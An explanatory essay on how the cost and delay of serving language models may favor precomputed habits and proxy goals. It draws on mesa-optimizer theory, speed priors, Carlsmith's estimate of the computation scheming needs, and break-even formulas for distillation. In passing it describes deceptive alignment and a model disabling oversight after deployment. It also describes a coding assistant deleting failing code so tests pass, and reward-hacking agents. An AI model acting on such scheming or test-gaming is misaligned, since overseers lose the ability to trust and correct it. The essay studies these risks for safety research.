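# How the Cost and Delay of Running AI Models Favor Fast, Precomputed Behavior

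## Background: precomputed responses, run-time reasoning and the question

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to requests. It gains this ability through training, a long and expensive process in which software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the output is good. Run time is the period after training, when the finished model answers requests. At run time, a model can work on an answer for a while, or it can respond immediately with what training has prepared. Working on an answer costs money and makes the user wait each time. A prepared response costs much less because the developer paid for most of it in advance.

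Companies with very many users therefore have a reason to prefer quick, prepared behavior. This also matters to AI safety researchers, because training may leave a system with habits of pursuing, for their own sake, things that were merely useful during training. If so, a company that saves on run-time computation could end up serving a system that acts on such habits more often than it needs to.

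### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce one token, the network runs once from input to output. This run, called a forward pass, takes a fixed amount of computation however hard the question is, and yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a text x₁ … xₙ is P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), so each token depends on all the tokens before it. Jin (2026) points out in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* that a text of n tokens therefore needs n passes one after another, and that extra hardware does not let two of them run at once.

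A language model reads text faster than it writes it. All the tokens of a prompt are available from the start, so the network can process them together. Each new output token needs its own pass, and for each pass the chip must fetch all the model's weights from memory again, along with the stored intermediate results for the text so far. Modern chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch data, so memory speed is the main limit on how fast a single answer appears, according to *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026). *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of image-and-text models on small devices, reports that an additional output token adds at least ten times as much delay as an additional input token.

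Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the arithmetic for the simplest case, one chip and a short text. The delay per token is the larger of two times:

- p × N / B, the time to read the weights, where N is the number of weights, p the bytes each one takes up and B the speed of the memory;
- 2 × N × b / C, the time to do the sums, where b is the number of requests the chip handles together and C its arithmetic speed.

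If a model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each and the memory delivers 3.5 terabytes a second, reading the weights once takes 40 milliseconds, so a user gets at most 25 tokens a second. Handling many requests together lets them share each reading, which lowers the cost per token until arithmetic becomes the slower part. Beyond that point, larger batches add delay without lowering the cost further. Providers can also split a model across many chips, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer, and past a certain number of chips the exchange takes more time than the splitting saves. Erdil's model therefore has a minimum delay that more spending cannot reduce, and near that limit a token takes about three times as much chip time as it does at the cheapest setting.

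The total time a user waits, according to a formula Microsoft gives its customers, is the time to the first token plus the time between tokens multiplied by the number of tokens. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* guide gives a rule of thumb that halving the output may halve the latency (the delay between a request and its answer), while halving the prompt may reduce it by only 1 to 5 percent.

Much of a model's output is now text that the user never sees. A model writes reasoning tokens to itself, before or between the parts of its answer, to break a problem down or try several approaches. OpenAI reports that its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them per request, and it charges for them as output. An answer on the company's developer forum, under the heading *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example with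 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token reply. The customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens. At an illustrative 20 milliseconds a token, the user would wait a minute for the reasoning before the six-second reply. In a sample record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* guide, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning.

A reasoning budget is a limit on how many reasoning tokens a model may use, or tends to use. Most developers now control it through an effort setting. OpenAI's settings run from none to max, though not every model accepts all of them, and Anthropic's five levels run from low to max. Anthropic's *Effort* guide describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a low setting, a Claude model still reasons about sufficiently hard problems, but less than it would at a higher setting, and it may not reason at all about easy requests. Most Claude models run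 at high by default, but Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, one level below its predecessor.

A fast policy is a model, or a mode of a model, that answers with little or no run-time reasoning. Developers often build one by distillation, which means training a cheaper model (or a cheaper mode of the same model) on the outputs of a more expensive one. OpenAI suggests distillation to customers who want to maintain quality with a smaller, faster model. When it works, the cheaper model answers in one pass, even where the more expensive one may have needed long reasoning to reach the same answer.

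### Direct and amortized optimization

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge set out a distinction that describes this tradeoff more exactly. Direct optimization means searching at run time for a good action in the current situation. A traditional chess program works this way. On each turn, it builds a new tree of possible moves, replies and counter-replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches and plays the move that leads to the best of them. If x is the position and R(x, a) is the estimated value of playing move a there, the program computes the a that makes R(x, a) largest. With more time, it can examine more moves and improve its estimates.

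Amortized optimization does the work beforehand. A developer collects many positions x, each with a good move y, and trains a network to predict the move directly from the position. Training adjusts the network's weights φ to minimize the average error between its move f(x; φ) and y over the whole collection. At run time, the network takes in a position and outputs a move without searching. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over a period of use. Here, the work of collecting data and training is spread over all the later moves, each of which takes little computation.

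With only the rules of chess and enough computation, a search program can find a move that nobody has ever played. The network has to be trained on millions of games first. In an unfamiliar position, its move is only as good as its generalization from those games, and extra time doesn't help because the network can't use it. Millidge concluded from this that a direct optimizer's safety depends almost entirely on its goal, because its behavior can depart without limit from what it did before. Millidge also concluded that for an amortized system, which tends to stay near the behavior it learned, the data matter as much as the goal, and the main danger is that a learned behavior carries over badly to a new case.

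Real systems mix the two, as Millidge stressed. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, searches a tree of moves, but it uses a trained network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate positions so that the search can stop early. People also mix them, acting on habit when a task is familiar or their attention is elsewhere, and planning when a problem is new and matters to them. Millidge guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that advanced AI would be a mixture that relies mostly on amortization, because it saves so much computation.

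In a language model, the single forward pass is the amortized part, and Millidge saw reasoning in text as a very basic form of direct optimization. A clearer example of direct optimization is a run-time search in which a developer has the model write twenty answers, scores them all with a second model and returns the best. Training the model until its first answer tends to score well amortizes that search.

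The line is less sharp than the chess example suggests. First, a trained network might search inside its own forward passes. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. Millidge thought a fixed-length forward pass left little room for a powerful one, but some of his readers replied that nobody knows what kind of architecture a search needs. Second, each reasoning token also comes from a forward pass, so a model can reason for pages using patterns it learned in training without ever comparing two courses of action. The number of reasoning tokens therefore measures the opportunity for direct optimization, but is only a loose measure of how much occurs.

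### Cached dispositions, and means that become ends

A cached disposition is a tendency that training has fixed in the weights. The system acts on it without working out each time whether it serves the goal. These tendencies are mostly useful, and every system needs them. The worry is about one kind, and the usual example is money.

Money has instrumental value, meaning that people want it for what it buys. They want health and pleasure at least partly for their own sake, so these have what philosophers call intrinsic value. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* that money is in itself no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, but that people can come to desire it for its own sake, as misers do, after long associating it with what it buys.

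A third person, between the ordinary saver and the miser, saves out of habit but would stop on realizing that the savings no longer had a use. This person has a cached disposition to save and no intrinsic desire for money. Over a short time, an observer couldn't tell the habitual saver from the miser. But once both have been shown that further saving will bring them nothing else they want, and have had time to take this in, only the miser will keep saving.

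The same ambiguity arises with AI. A model can learn to pursue a proxy, meaning something that accompanied the goal during training, in place of the goal itself. A coding assistant might learn to make tests pass because passing tests and working software nearly always came together in training. If it later makes a test pass by deleting the part that fails, it may be acting on a habit that a moment's reasoning would correct, or it may have passing tests as its aim. Researchers who study learned optimization have argued that limiting run time favors such proxies because they take little computation to act on.

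Prompt caching, despite its similar name, is an unrelated billing and engineering feature. When many requests begin with the same long text, such as a set of instructions, a provider can store the network's intermediate results for that text and reuse them. By OpenAI's figures, at its usual rates, processing a shared opening for ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it for one, compared with ten times as much without caching. Anthropic uses the same method in its coding agent, Claude Code, which would otherwise have to process the whole conversation again at every turn. The model still generates each answer anew, with as much reasoning as before, and what it tends to do doesn't change.

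### The question and its three claims

Every practical system relies on cached dispositions to some degree, so the question here is whether the served configuration relies on them more than the best available configuration does, and whether cost and delay are the reason. The served configuration is the model, effort setting and tools that a given user gets. The best available configuration is the strongest combination of these that the provider could have run for the same request. For time-sensitive applications, Anthropic suggests its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at low effort, and gives summarizing a customer's comment as the example. The company could instead run its much larger Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting on the same comment.

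Extra reasoning may well make no difference to a two-sentence summary, and the best configuration is not always the one that reasons the most. Anthropic tells developers that Fable 5.2 shows most of its gain in capability by the high setting, and that max often adds little over the level below it. Configurations therefore have to be compared by their behavior, with token counts used to suggest where differences might be found.

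The suspicion that serving costs push AI toward means pursued as ends rests on three claims:

1. Cost and latency cut the amount of run-time reasoning that users get.
2. A system that reasons less relies more on cached dispositions.
3. Those dispositions include instrumental aims that the system values for themselves.

The suspicion is correct only if all three claims are true, and each could be true while the next was false. Product settings, prices and token counts help show whether cost reduces reasoning. Providers do face pressure to reduce cost and delay, but they can respond in ways other than cutting reasoning. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it accepts. Jin notes that the resulting text has exactly the same probabilities as text from the large model alone, so the user waits less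 and loses no reasoning. Cheaper tokens may also lead customers to buy more of them.

If a provider does cut reasoning, the missing tokens may have been padding. Losing them may also cause plain mistakes, such as a wrong sum, which don't indicate a disposition. Anthropic warns that on long agent tasks Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check. This could be habit taking over from deliberation, or training could have taught the model to economize whenever the setting is low. The effort level also becomes part of the prompt, so changing it changes the instructions as well as the amount of reasoning. If the provider serves a smaller model, the weights differ too, and so do any habits they hold. The cleanest evidence would come from testing a single model under different reasoning budgets, in situations where its habitual response differs from its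 considered one.

Even a clear finding of that sort would not show what the habits are. A model that answers quickly may fall back on politeness, a preferred code layout or refusing dangerous requests, and none of these need be a means that has become an end. To show that one has, an experimenter would have to put the system in the miser's position, where the means plainly no longer serves its purpose and the system has had the chance to notice. Such aims can also arise for reasons unrelated to serving costs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, starts from the fact that reward functions, the scores that steer training, often mix what people want for itself with what they believe will lead to it. In the paper's simple example, even a slight mixture produces severe misalignment. A system with that flaw in its reward could reason for longer and pursue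 the wrong thing more effectively. Finding instrumental aims valued for themselves in a deployed model would therefore not show that the pressure to save on run-time reasoning had caused them, or even that more reasoning would weaken them.

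## Theory of learned optimization: how a limit on run time favors precomputed proxies

A flawed reward can lead a system to value instrumental aims for themselves. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described another way this can happen, which starts from a limit on run-time computation. They asked when training would produce a mesa-optimizer and what it would pursue. They ran no experiments, partly because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and partly because nobody had a general test for whether a network searches internally. Their argument can therefore suggest the direction of a run-time limit's effect, but not its size.

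### Optimization during training and at run time

Hubinger and colleagues suppose that good performance takes some minimum amount of optimization, which they measure in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidate policies, so narrowing 1,024 candidates to one takes ten bits. Training can do this work by tuning the weights, or the trained model can do it at run time by searching for a good action. Tuning has to cover every situation the model may face, while a run-time search only has to handle the current one.

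Their toy model has N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training then settles on this amount of run-time search:

x* = argmaxₓ [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

- x is the optimization power, in bits, that the model applies at run time in each situation.
- P is the total optimization power that training applies, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- f(x) is the part of P that training must spend to produce a model capable of x bits of search.
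- N is the number of situations.
- argmaxₓ means "the value of x that makes the bracket largest", and x* is that value.

After building the search ability, training has P − f(x) left for tuning. It must divide this among N situations, so each gets (P − f(x)) / N. The model's own search isn't divided, so each situation gets all of x. As N grows, each situation gets less tuning and run-time search becomes more attractive. The paper illustrates this with evolution. Plants follow fairly simple policies that evolution tuned directly, whereas animals with nervous systems can work out responses to circumstances that none of their ancestors met.

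The formula holds only when f(x) is no larger than P, and the hardware limits how large x can be. It also assumes that the cost of building a search ability doesn't depend on N and that situations have nothing in common, which is rarely true. The paper acknowledges "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

The paper gives no numbers, so the following extension, which is not in the paper, supplies some and adds a penalty for run time. If f(x) = x², N = 100 and P = 10,000, the bracket becomes 100 − x²/100 + x, which is largest at x = 50. Each situation then gets 75 bits from tuning and 50 from run-time search, so 40 percent of the 125-bit total comes at run time.

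If training now subtracts a penalty of 0.4 for every bit of run-time search, it maximizes 100 − x²/100 + 0.6x, and the best x falls to 30. Tuning then supplies 91 bits and run-time search supplies 30, or 25 percent of the 121-bit total before the penalty. The penalty lowers performance by about 3 percent and run-time search by 40 percent.

The loss is small because the curve is flat at its top. At x = 50, the last bit of search adds as much to the total as it takes away from tuning, so removing it changes the total very little. A charge of 0.2 would lower x to 40 and the total by 1. Removing the next ten bits would lower the total by 3 more. Any smooth f gives the same pattern, although the amounts differ. The loss grows with variety, and with N = 150, the charge of 0.4 lowers the total by about 6 percent. In this model, a modest charge on run time can therefore shift a good deal of work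 into training without a drop in performance that a developer would easily notice.

### Heuristics, proxies and a double-edged penalty

The charge is a simple version of what Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty. They expected such a penalty to make training find useful heuristics in advance instead of leaving the model to search when it runs. They also speculated that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output, which determines its run time, and its size is the number of gates.

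A limit on run time penalizes a model less if the model can store intermediate results and return to them, because it then has more time to compute than a model that must finish within one pass. The 2019 paper made this point about recurrent networks, which pass results from one step to the next. Reasoning tokens now do something similar for language models, so a tight reasoning budget restores some of the time pressure that reasoning had relieved.

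The argument so far is about heuristics, which need not be ends. A system made up only of heuristics has no internal objective, so it pursues nothing for its own sake, in the paper's sense. The argument about ends applies to systems that search.

Such a system needs a standard for comparing actions. If that standard is the training goal, the system has to infer at run time which features of its situation lead to the goal, which takes computation and may go wrong. Training can make this inference unnecessary by building good proxies into the system's objective. Hubinger and colleagues therefore describe the choice of proxies as a form of precomputation. Their example is again evolution, which selects for reproduction but produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers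 its chance of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that inference.

Using a proxy to save computation is worthwhile only if the link between the proxy and the goal is fairly stable. The link can be imperfect because the system can spend the saved computation on better plans. A more complex environment increases the saving and offers more proxies to choose from.

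This is why the paper calls a time penalty "a double-edged sword". It makes mesa-optimizers less likely to arise, but makes those that do arise more likely to pursue proxies. If the right goal takes much longer to apply, training might even produce a system that has a proxy goal and performs worse than a system with the right goal would.

Some proxies are means to the training goal that a model has come to value as ends, while others are ends that the model pursues by achieving the training goal. Suppose training rewards a robot for cleaning floors. If the robot comes to value sweeping dusty floors, it treats a means as an end, and given the chance it will scatter the dust and sweep again. If it values having dust in its vacuum cleaner, it cleans floors only to get dust, and it may move on to the soil in a potted plant. The precomputation argument fits the first case better, since a proxy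 saves inference when pursuing it reliably brings about the goal.

Both robots clean well in training, so their behavior there doesn't reveal what they value. Similarly, in the paper's example, a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, so a system that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light will press equally often. When behavior fits either aim, a small difference in computing time could determine which one the system learns.

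The two halves of the paper together allow for a system that reasons at length about how to reach a goal but never examines the goal itself. A varied environment favors searching for actions at run time, and complexity favors giving that search ready-made goals. Measuring only the length of such a system's reasoning would miss its dependence on precomputed proxies.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, applies similar reasoning to language models. It suggests that speed might favor a "kludge" of drives tied to particular contexts, because these are quicker to act on than a general plan. Mallen and Shlegeris add that kludges might not win, because training strengthens the more general motive in each new environment where the drives don't fit but the model can tell which actions would score well. A general planner could also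 use fast heuristics for routine cases and keep its plan for the rest.

A toy model of reinforcement learning in *Physics of RL* (2026) bears on that doubt. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned reward, and a model can earn reward by reasoning about the grading or by using a skill specific to the task. In simulations, more varied environments made reasoning about reward more likely to dominate, provided it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the specific skills. This matches the effect of a larger N in the 2019 model. But the essay explicitly leaves out speed penalties, such as penalties for long reasoning, so it doesn't estimate how much variety would outweigh a given penalty.

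A follow-up to the 2025 essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), treats the proxies in a kludge as ends in themselves, tuned to do well in training. It argues that a system that cares about them is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently, whereas a system that seeks long-term power may try to disable oversight once deployed. A kludge of proxies may therefore be less dangerous. The follow-up also acknowledges that the selection model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main influence on what an AI system ends up wanting. A limit on run-time reasoning would presumably affect that influence too.

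### Carlsmith on the cost of scheming

Some safety researchers have hoped to use time pressure to discourage deceptive alignment. In deceptive alignment, a model with some other goal realizes that poor scores would lead training to change that goal, so it behaves well until the threat has passed. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that such a model must work out what training rewards and watch for chances to defect, while a model that values the training goal can get on with the task. A time penalty would favor the second model, although on a hard task the extra work might be a small part of the total.

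In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a model needs for scheming, by which he means doing well in training as a way to gain power later. He imagines a network that takes up to 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the model must decide to play along before it begins the task, and deciding takes at least ten steps, scheming uses about 0.1 percent of the available computation.

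Simplicity could favor schemers because many goals would lead a model to scheme, so training could settle on one that is simpler to represent. Carlsmith estimated that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model's weights. Proportionally, the extra computation for scheming is a thousand times larger than the saving in weights, so he concluded that schemers' speed disadvantage probably outweighs their simplicity advantage. He called the calculation hazy. It compares two different resources, and it may not apply to a model that can scheme in parallel with its work or remember an earlier decision.

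In a footnote, Carlsmith raises the possibility that a model stores the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it again each time. Training could then reinforce that conclusion, since it produces good behavior, and discard the goals that originally led to it. The model would still be disposed to do well in training after losing the goals this served, much as a miser goes on saving after forgetting what the money was for. This might not happen, because a stored conclusion takes up room in the weights and the model could derive it again whenever necessary. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a related process in which a schemer never needs to do anything in training except get reward, so its other motives waste away from lack of use.

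Carlsmith also considers whether people do a task better when they value it for itself. He imagines two equally able people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other for a distant payment that will buy paperclips. He would bet on the first, whose tastes and habits are directed at the bricks. But people often work well for purely instrumental reasons, and he puts little weight on the analogy.

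He doubted that training is sensitive to such small differences. A saving of 0.1 percent matters only if training optimizes hard enough to find it. The size of the scratchpad a developer gives the model, or the point at which training stops, could easily matter more. Overall, he estimated a 25 percent chance that ordinary training of a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model would produce a schemer, so he did not treat the speed argument as a reason for confidence.

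This doubt applies most strongly to a few steps inside a forward pass. A model that writes thousands of reasoning tokens may spend a large share of its computation on them, so penalizing their number would have a noticeable effect on training. Using precomputed proxies could also save enough to affect training if inferring them at run time takes a lot of computation. Hubinger and colleagues thought that early humans might have needed an infeasible amount of computation to infer all their proxies. Carlsmith's 0.1 percent therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of how much computation a system saves by using proxies.

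### Speed priors and their limits

In *Loss bounds and time complexity for speed priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter define a speed prior as essentially a probability distribution that gives low probability to strings that cannot be computed efficiently. They trace the idea to Schmidhuber's 2002 work. In AI safety, the term covers any training bias toward models that work quickly. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) argues that such a bias disfavors deceptive programs. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) compares fast and slow mesa-optimizers and reaches the conclusion in its title.

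Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a reason to doubt this hope. It considers tasks that themselves involve learning, such as classifying an image with the help of a fresh set of training examples. With enough such tasks, storing an answer for every case takes more computation than learning at run time, so the fastest system would search for a good model and run it. But a fast search finds models that are easy to find, which need not be fast themselves, so the speed limit on the outer system doesn't carry over to the inner one. Hubinger shows that if the search finds a deceptive model for even one task, the tasks can be combined into a larger one whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

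The proof assumes that such tasks exist, which readers questioned. One objected that the fastest program would have the right policy built in, because searching takes extra computation. Hubinger replied that a minimal circuit has to be small as well as fast, which rules out a giant table of answers, and that for a large enough family of problems, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, a general search method is hard to beat. The objector agreed that a table would fail but still expected the fastest solution to combine very good precomputed heuristics.

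In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger stressed the role of memory. If a deceptive model can store what it has learned about the training goal, deception adds only the time needed to look it up. This makes a speed penalty a weaker defense against deception. It also shows that such a penalty rewards caching whatever a system would otherwise have to work out repeatedly, whether or not the result is harmful.

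The essay also gives an example of precomputation failing when no goals are involved. A developer trains a model to predict how spheres move in a box, and nearly all collisions during training are between neighbors. Under a speed prior, the model learns to check only neighbors, because that saves time. Once the spheres mix, its predictions become inaccurate. More varied training data would fix this fault. A strong enough preference for speed yields a table of memorized answers, which is useless for any case not in the table.

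Hubinger thought that favoring speed more would probably make models safer on balance but might make them less competitive. The speed-prior literature is therefore better evidence that time pressure favors cached dispositions than that those dispositions are dangerous.

### What a slight confusion of means and ends can cost

Marklund and colleagues calculate the possible damage in an example with three states. In the "common state" an agent gets no reward, and each attempt to move to the "instrumental goal" succeeds only with a small probability ε. At the instrumental goal the agent gets a reward of −1 per step, and it can stay there or move on to the "terminal goal", which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, and the worst is to stay at the instrumental goal forever.

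With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the reward function mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20 = 1 in place of its true cost, a round earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward will stay there and get the worst possible result.

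The paper defines the degree of confusion, β, by the equation

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

where r is the true reward, r̂ the mistaken one, and V* the value of a state, meaning how much reward an agent following the best policy can expect from there on, relative to the average. The constants c and k only change the scale, and c must be positive. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of confusion, however small, an agent that maximizes r̂ ends up with −1 per step once M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a β of about 6 percent is sufficient.

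V* is itself a precomputed answer, since it summarizes the future so that an agent needn't plan the whole route. If the common state has value 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.6 and the terminal goal about 19.8. An agent that uses these values as a guide, always heading for the higher one, leaves the instrumental goal for the terminal one. An agent that instead receives the values as reward stays at the instrumental goal, collecting 18.6 on every step. Both agents rely on the same stored values, but only the second treats the means as an end, so heavy reliance on cached values is not enough by itself to produce this failure.

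Ordinary methods of learning a reward from people's choices can confuse value with reward. People choose with the future in mind, but the standard method treats their choices as evidence of immediate reward. The paper proves that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the data are plentiful and cover all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. A similar problem appeared in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but its learned reward was high for climbing, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

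An environment is vulnerable when the agent can rarely reach the states with high reward but can often return to a state that is valuable as a step toward them and earns less than average in itself. The paper's hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a short time, so it keeps setting short exercises and never completes a cure, which would end the rewards. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a general version for future work.

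This model doesn't limit run time, so the result is evidence only about how much harm a misplaced final goal can do, not about whether saving computation creates one.

### When serving costs act like a penalty during training

The arguments from Hubinger and colleagues and from the speed-prior literature concern a penalty applied while training changes the weights. Serving costs mostly take effect later, when developers choose which model to offer and how long it may reason. The extended toy model shows why the timing matters. Suppose the model is trained without a penalty, so that x is 50, and the developer then cuts run-time search to 30.

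| Case | Bits from tuning | Bits from run-time search | Total | Share at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 75 | 50 | 125 | 40% |
| Charge during training | 91 | 30 | 121 | 25% |
| Cut after training | 75 | 30 | 105 | 29% |

A late cut increases the precomputed share only by shrinking the rest. Training has added no new heuristics or proxies, and the total has fallen by 20 instead of 4. A real system may therefore rely more on the heuristics and proxies it already has, but the cut cannot have created them.

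Cutting run time after training need not make behavior worse, either. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system with the wrong goal that can pursue it in a simple, harmless way or a complicated, harmful one. The system behaves well until it has run long enough to find the complicated way, so less run time would keep it harmless. But they also list a change in run time between training and use as one difference a deceptive system might use to tell that training is over.

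The gap may close, because a developer who expects to serve a model cheaply has a reason to train it under similar limits. In the table, retraining for the lower limit would recover 16 of the 20 lost bits. The most direct way to train under such limits is to subtract reward for long reasoning, which is a time penalty in the full sense of the theory. A penalty on every token affects easy and hard requests alike, while a cap affects only requests that would exceed it.

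Distillation also brings the limit into training, because the cheap model's weights adapt to answering quickly. But the cheap model learns from the expensive model's outputs, not directly from the original goal. If those outputs already serve a proxy, the cheap model can learn the same behavior even if no time penalty favored it. A developer who picks a small network to reduce later running costs imposes a limit even earlier, because the forward pass is then the same length in training and in use.

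Developers also select among finished models. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that companies test candidates before release and adjust their training in response. If a company rejects candidates that are too slow or expensive, serving costs influence which dispositions reach users. This influence is weak by the 2019 paper's measure, because choosing one candidate out of sixteen supplies only four bits. It becomes stronger when the company uses the test results to design the next training run.

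The theory applies least well when a provider lowers the effort setting on an existing model, because the weights do not change and any proxies in them arose under the conditions of training. The exception is a model whose training already included low-effort answers. In that case, training shaped the model's low-effort behavior under that setting's own limit on run time, even if the provider made the setting the default only later.

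## Cost models: when it pays to move computation from serving into training

A developer has reason to train a model for cheap answering only if the later savings exceed the expense, and that depends mostly on how many requests the model will answer. If T is the one-time cost of training, Q the number of requests over the model's life and c the cost of answering one of them, the total cost is

T + Q × c

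Training costs the same however many people use the model, while the total cost of serving grows with every request. With few users, a developer spends least by keeping the training cost, T, low and accepting a high cost per request, c. With enough users, a very expensive addition to training pays for itself even if it lowers c only slightly.

### The break-even point for distillation

Suppose a company has a large model that answers each request at cost c_large. For an additional sum D, it could distill a cheaper model that answers at cost c_small. It has already paid for the large model, so it only needs to compare Q × c_large with D + Q × c_small. The two are equal when

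Q = D / (c_large − c_small)

Suppose D is $2 million, and an answer costs 2 cents from the large model and 0.1 cent from the small one. Each answer from the small model saves 1.9 cents, so the company breaks even after about 105 million answers. A service that answers a billion requests a day breaks even in about two and a half hours and saves $19 million a day from then on. A company with 10,000 requests a day would need almost 29 years. But a provider that pools the requests of 10,000 such companies breaks even in about 25 hours, so small customers can get a distilled model too.

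Lowering the effort setting on an existing model is even easier. Unless the provider trains the model specially for that setting, there is no D to recover, and the saving starts with the first request.

The formula assumes that both models answer equally well. If the small model makes e more errors per request and each error costs λ, the saving per request falls to c_large − c_small − e × λ. With one extra error per hundred requests, the break-even point rises to about 222 million requests if each error costs $1. If each error costs $1.90, the saving is zero and the company never recovers D. The result therefore depends on whose losses the company includes in λ.

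### Why batching does not shorten the wait

As a formula, the waiting time described earlier is

t₀ + n / s

where t₀ is the time to the first token, n the number of output tokens and s the number generated per second. At 100 tokens a second, 3,000 reasoning tokens add 30 seconds.

Batching lowers the cost of those tokens but does little to shorten the wait. In the single-chip model described earlier, the best batch size is p × C / (2 × B), where p is the number of bytes per weight, C the chip's arithmetic speed and B its memory speed. For a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations and reads 3.3 trillion bytes a second, with two-byte weights, that comes to about 300 requests. The cost of reading the weights is then split among those 300 requests, but each request's 3,000 reasoning tokens still need 3,000 forward passes, one after another.

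Erdil estimated how fast Nvidia's H100 chips could run various models with speculative decoding. The maximum speed, regardless of cost, was 189 tokens a second for Meta's Llama 3 70B and 122 for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. At those speeds, 3,000 tokens would take about 16 and 25 seconds, respectively, compared with 28 and 49 seconds in setups that balanced speed against cost. Across the three chip generations Erdil compared, each new one raised speed by only about 25 percent at a given cost per token.

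Customers seem to value speed highly. To match market prices and speeds, Erdil had to assume that a token's value to a customer rises with roughly the cube of generation speed, so doubling the speed makes the token worth about eight times as much. Providers therefore have a reason to shorten reasoning even when tokens are cheap.

### Scaling laws that include serving

Developers can also reduce serving costs by training a smaller network from the start. They use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, to predict how good a model of a given size will be. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 arrived at

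loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / M^0.28

where N is the number of weights, M the number of training tokens, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. Training takes about 6 × N × M arithmetic operations. For a fixed training budget, the loss is lowest at roughly 20 training tokens per weight.

That rule ignores what happens after training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the 2 × N operations that each token takes at run time. They fixed the loss and looked for the N and M that minimize

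6 × N × M + 2 × N × S

where S is the number of tokens the model will read and write in its lifetime. A smaller model needs more training to reach the same loss, but then saves computation on every token. The extra training corresponds to D in the distillation formula.

In one modeled case, a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-weight model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can reduce total computation by 17 percent by training a 7-billion-weight model for longer. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-weight model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-weight model trained on 2.84 times the data, which reduces total computation by 28 percent.

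The savings in money can be much larger than those in computation, because generating tokens one after another leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips use 50 percent of that capacity in training and 1 percent when generating output. On that assumption, serving 2 trillion tokens with a standard 70-billion-weight model takes only 1.3 percent more computation than with the model of equal quality that needs the least computation, but costs 36 percent more than with the cheapest one.

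The cost estimates assumed an average reply of 215 tokens. At 1.5 billion requests, replacing a 30-billion-weight model with a 16-billion-weight one was 17 percent cheaper. If each reply also came with 3,000 reasoning tokens, about 100 million requests would produce the same amount of output, so long reasoning strengthens the case for a smaller model.

To test whether small models keep improving with more data, the team trained 47 models, the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per weight. The loss kept falling, but more slowly than formulas fitted to shorter runs predicted. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. The method requires a developer to estimate demand before training, and it treats models with equal loss as equally good, even though they could behave differently in a particular situation.

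A smaller network does less computation in each forward pass, so some of the work has moved from run time into training. But a service can use the saved computation to run the model more often. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* by letting a model try each question several times. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of r independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^r. With a fixed run-time budget, r is the budget divided by 2N, where N is the number of parameters, so a smaller model gets more tries. A model that is right 5 percent of the time has a 75 percent chance of at least one right answer in 27 tries.

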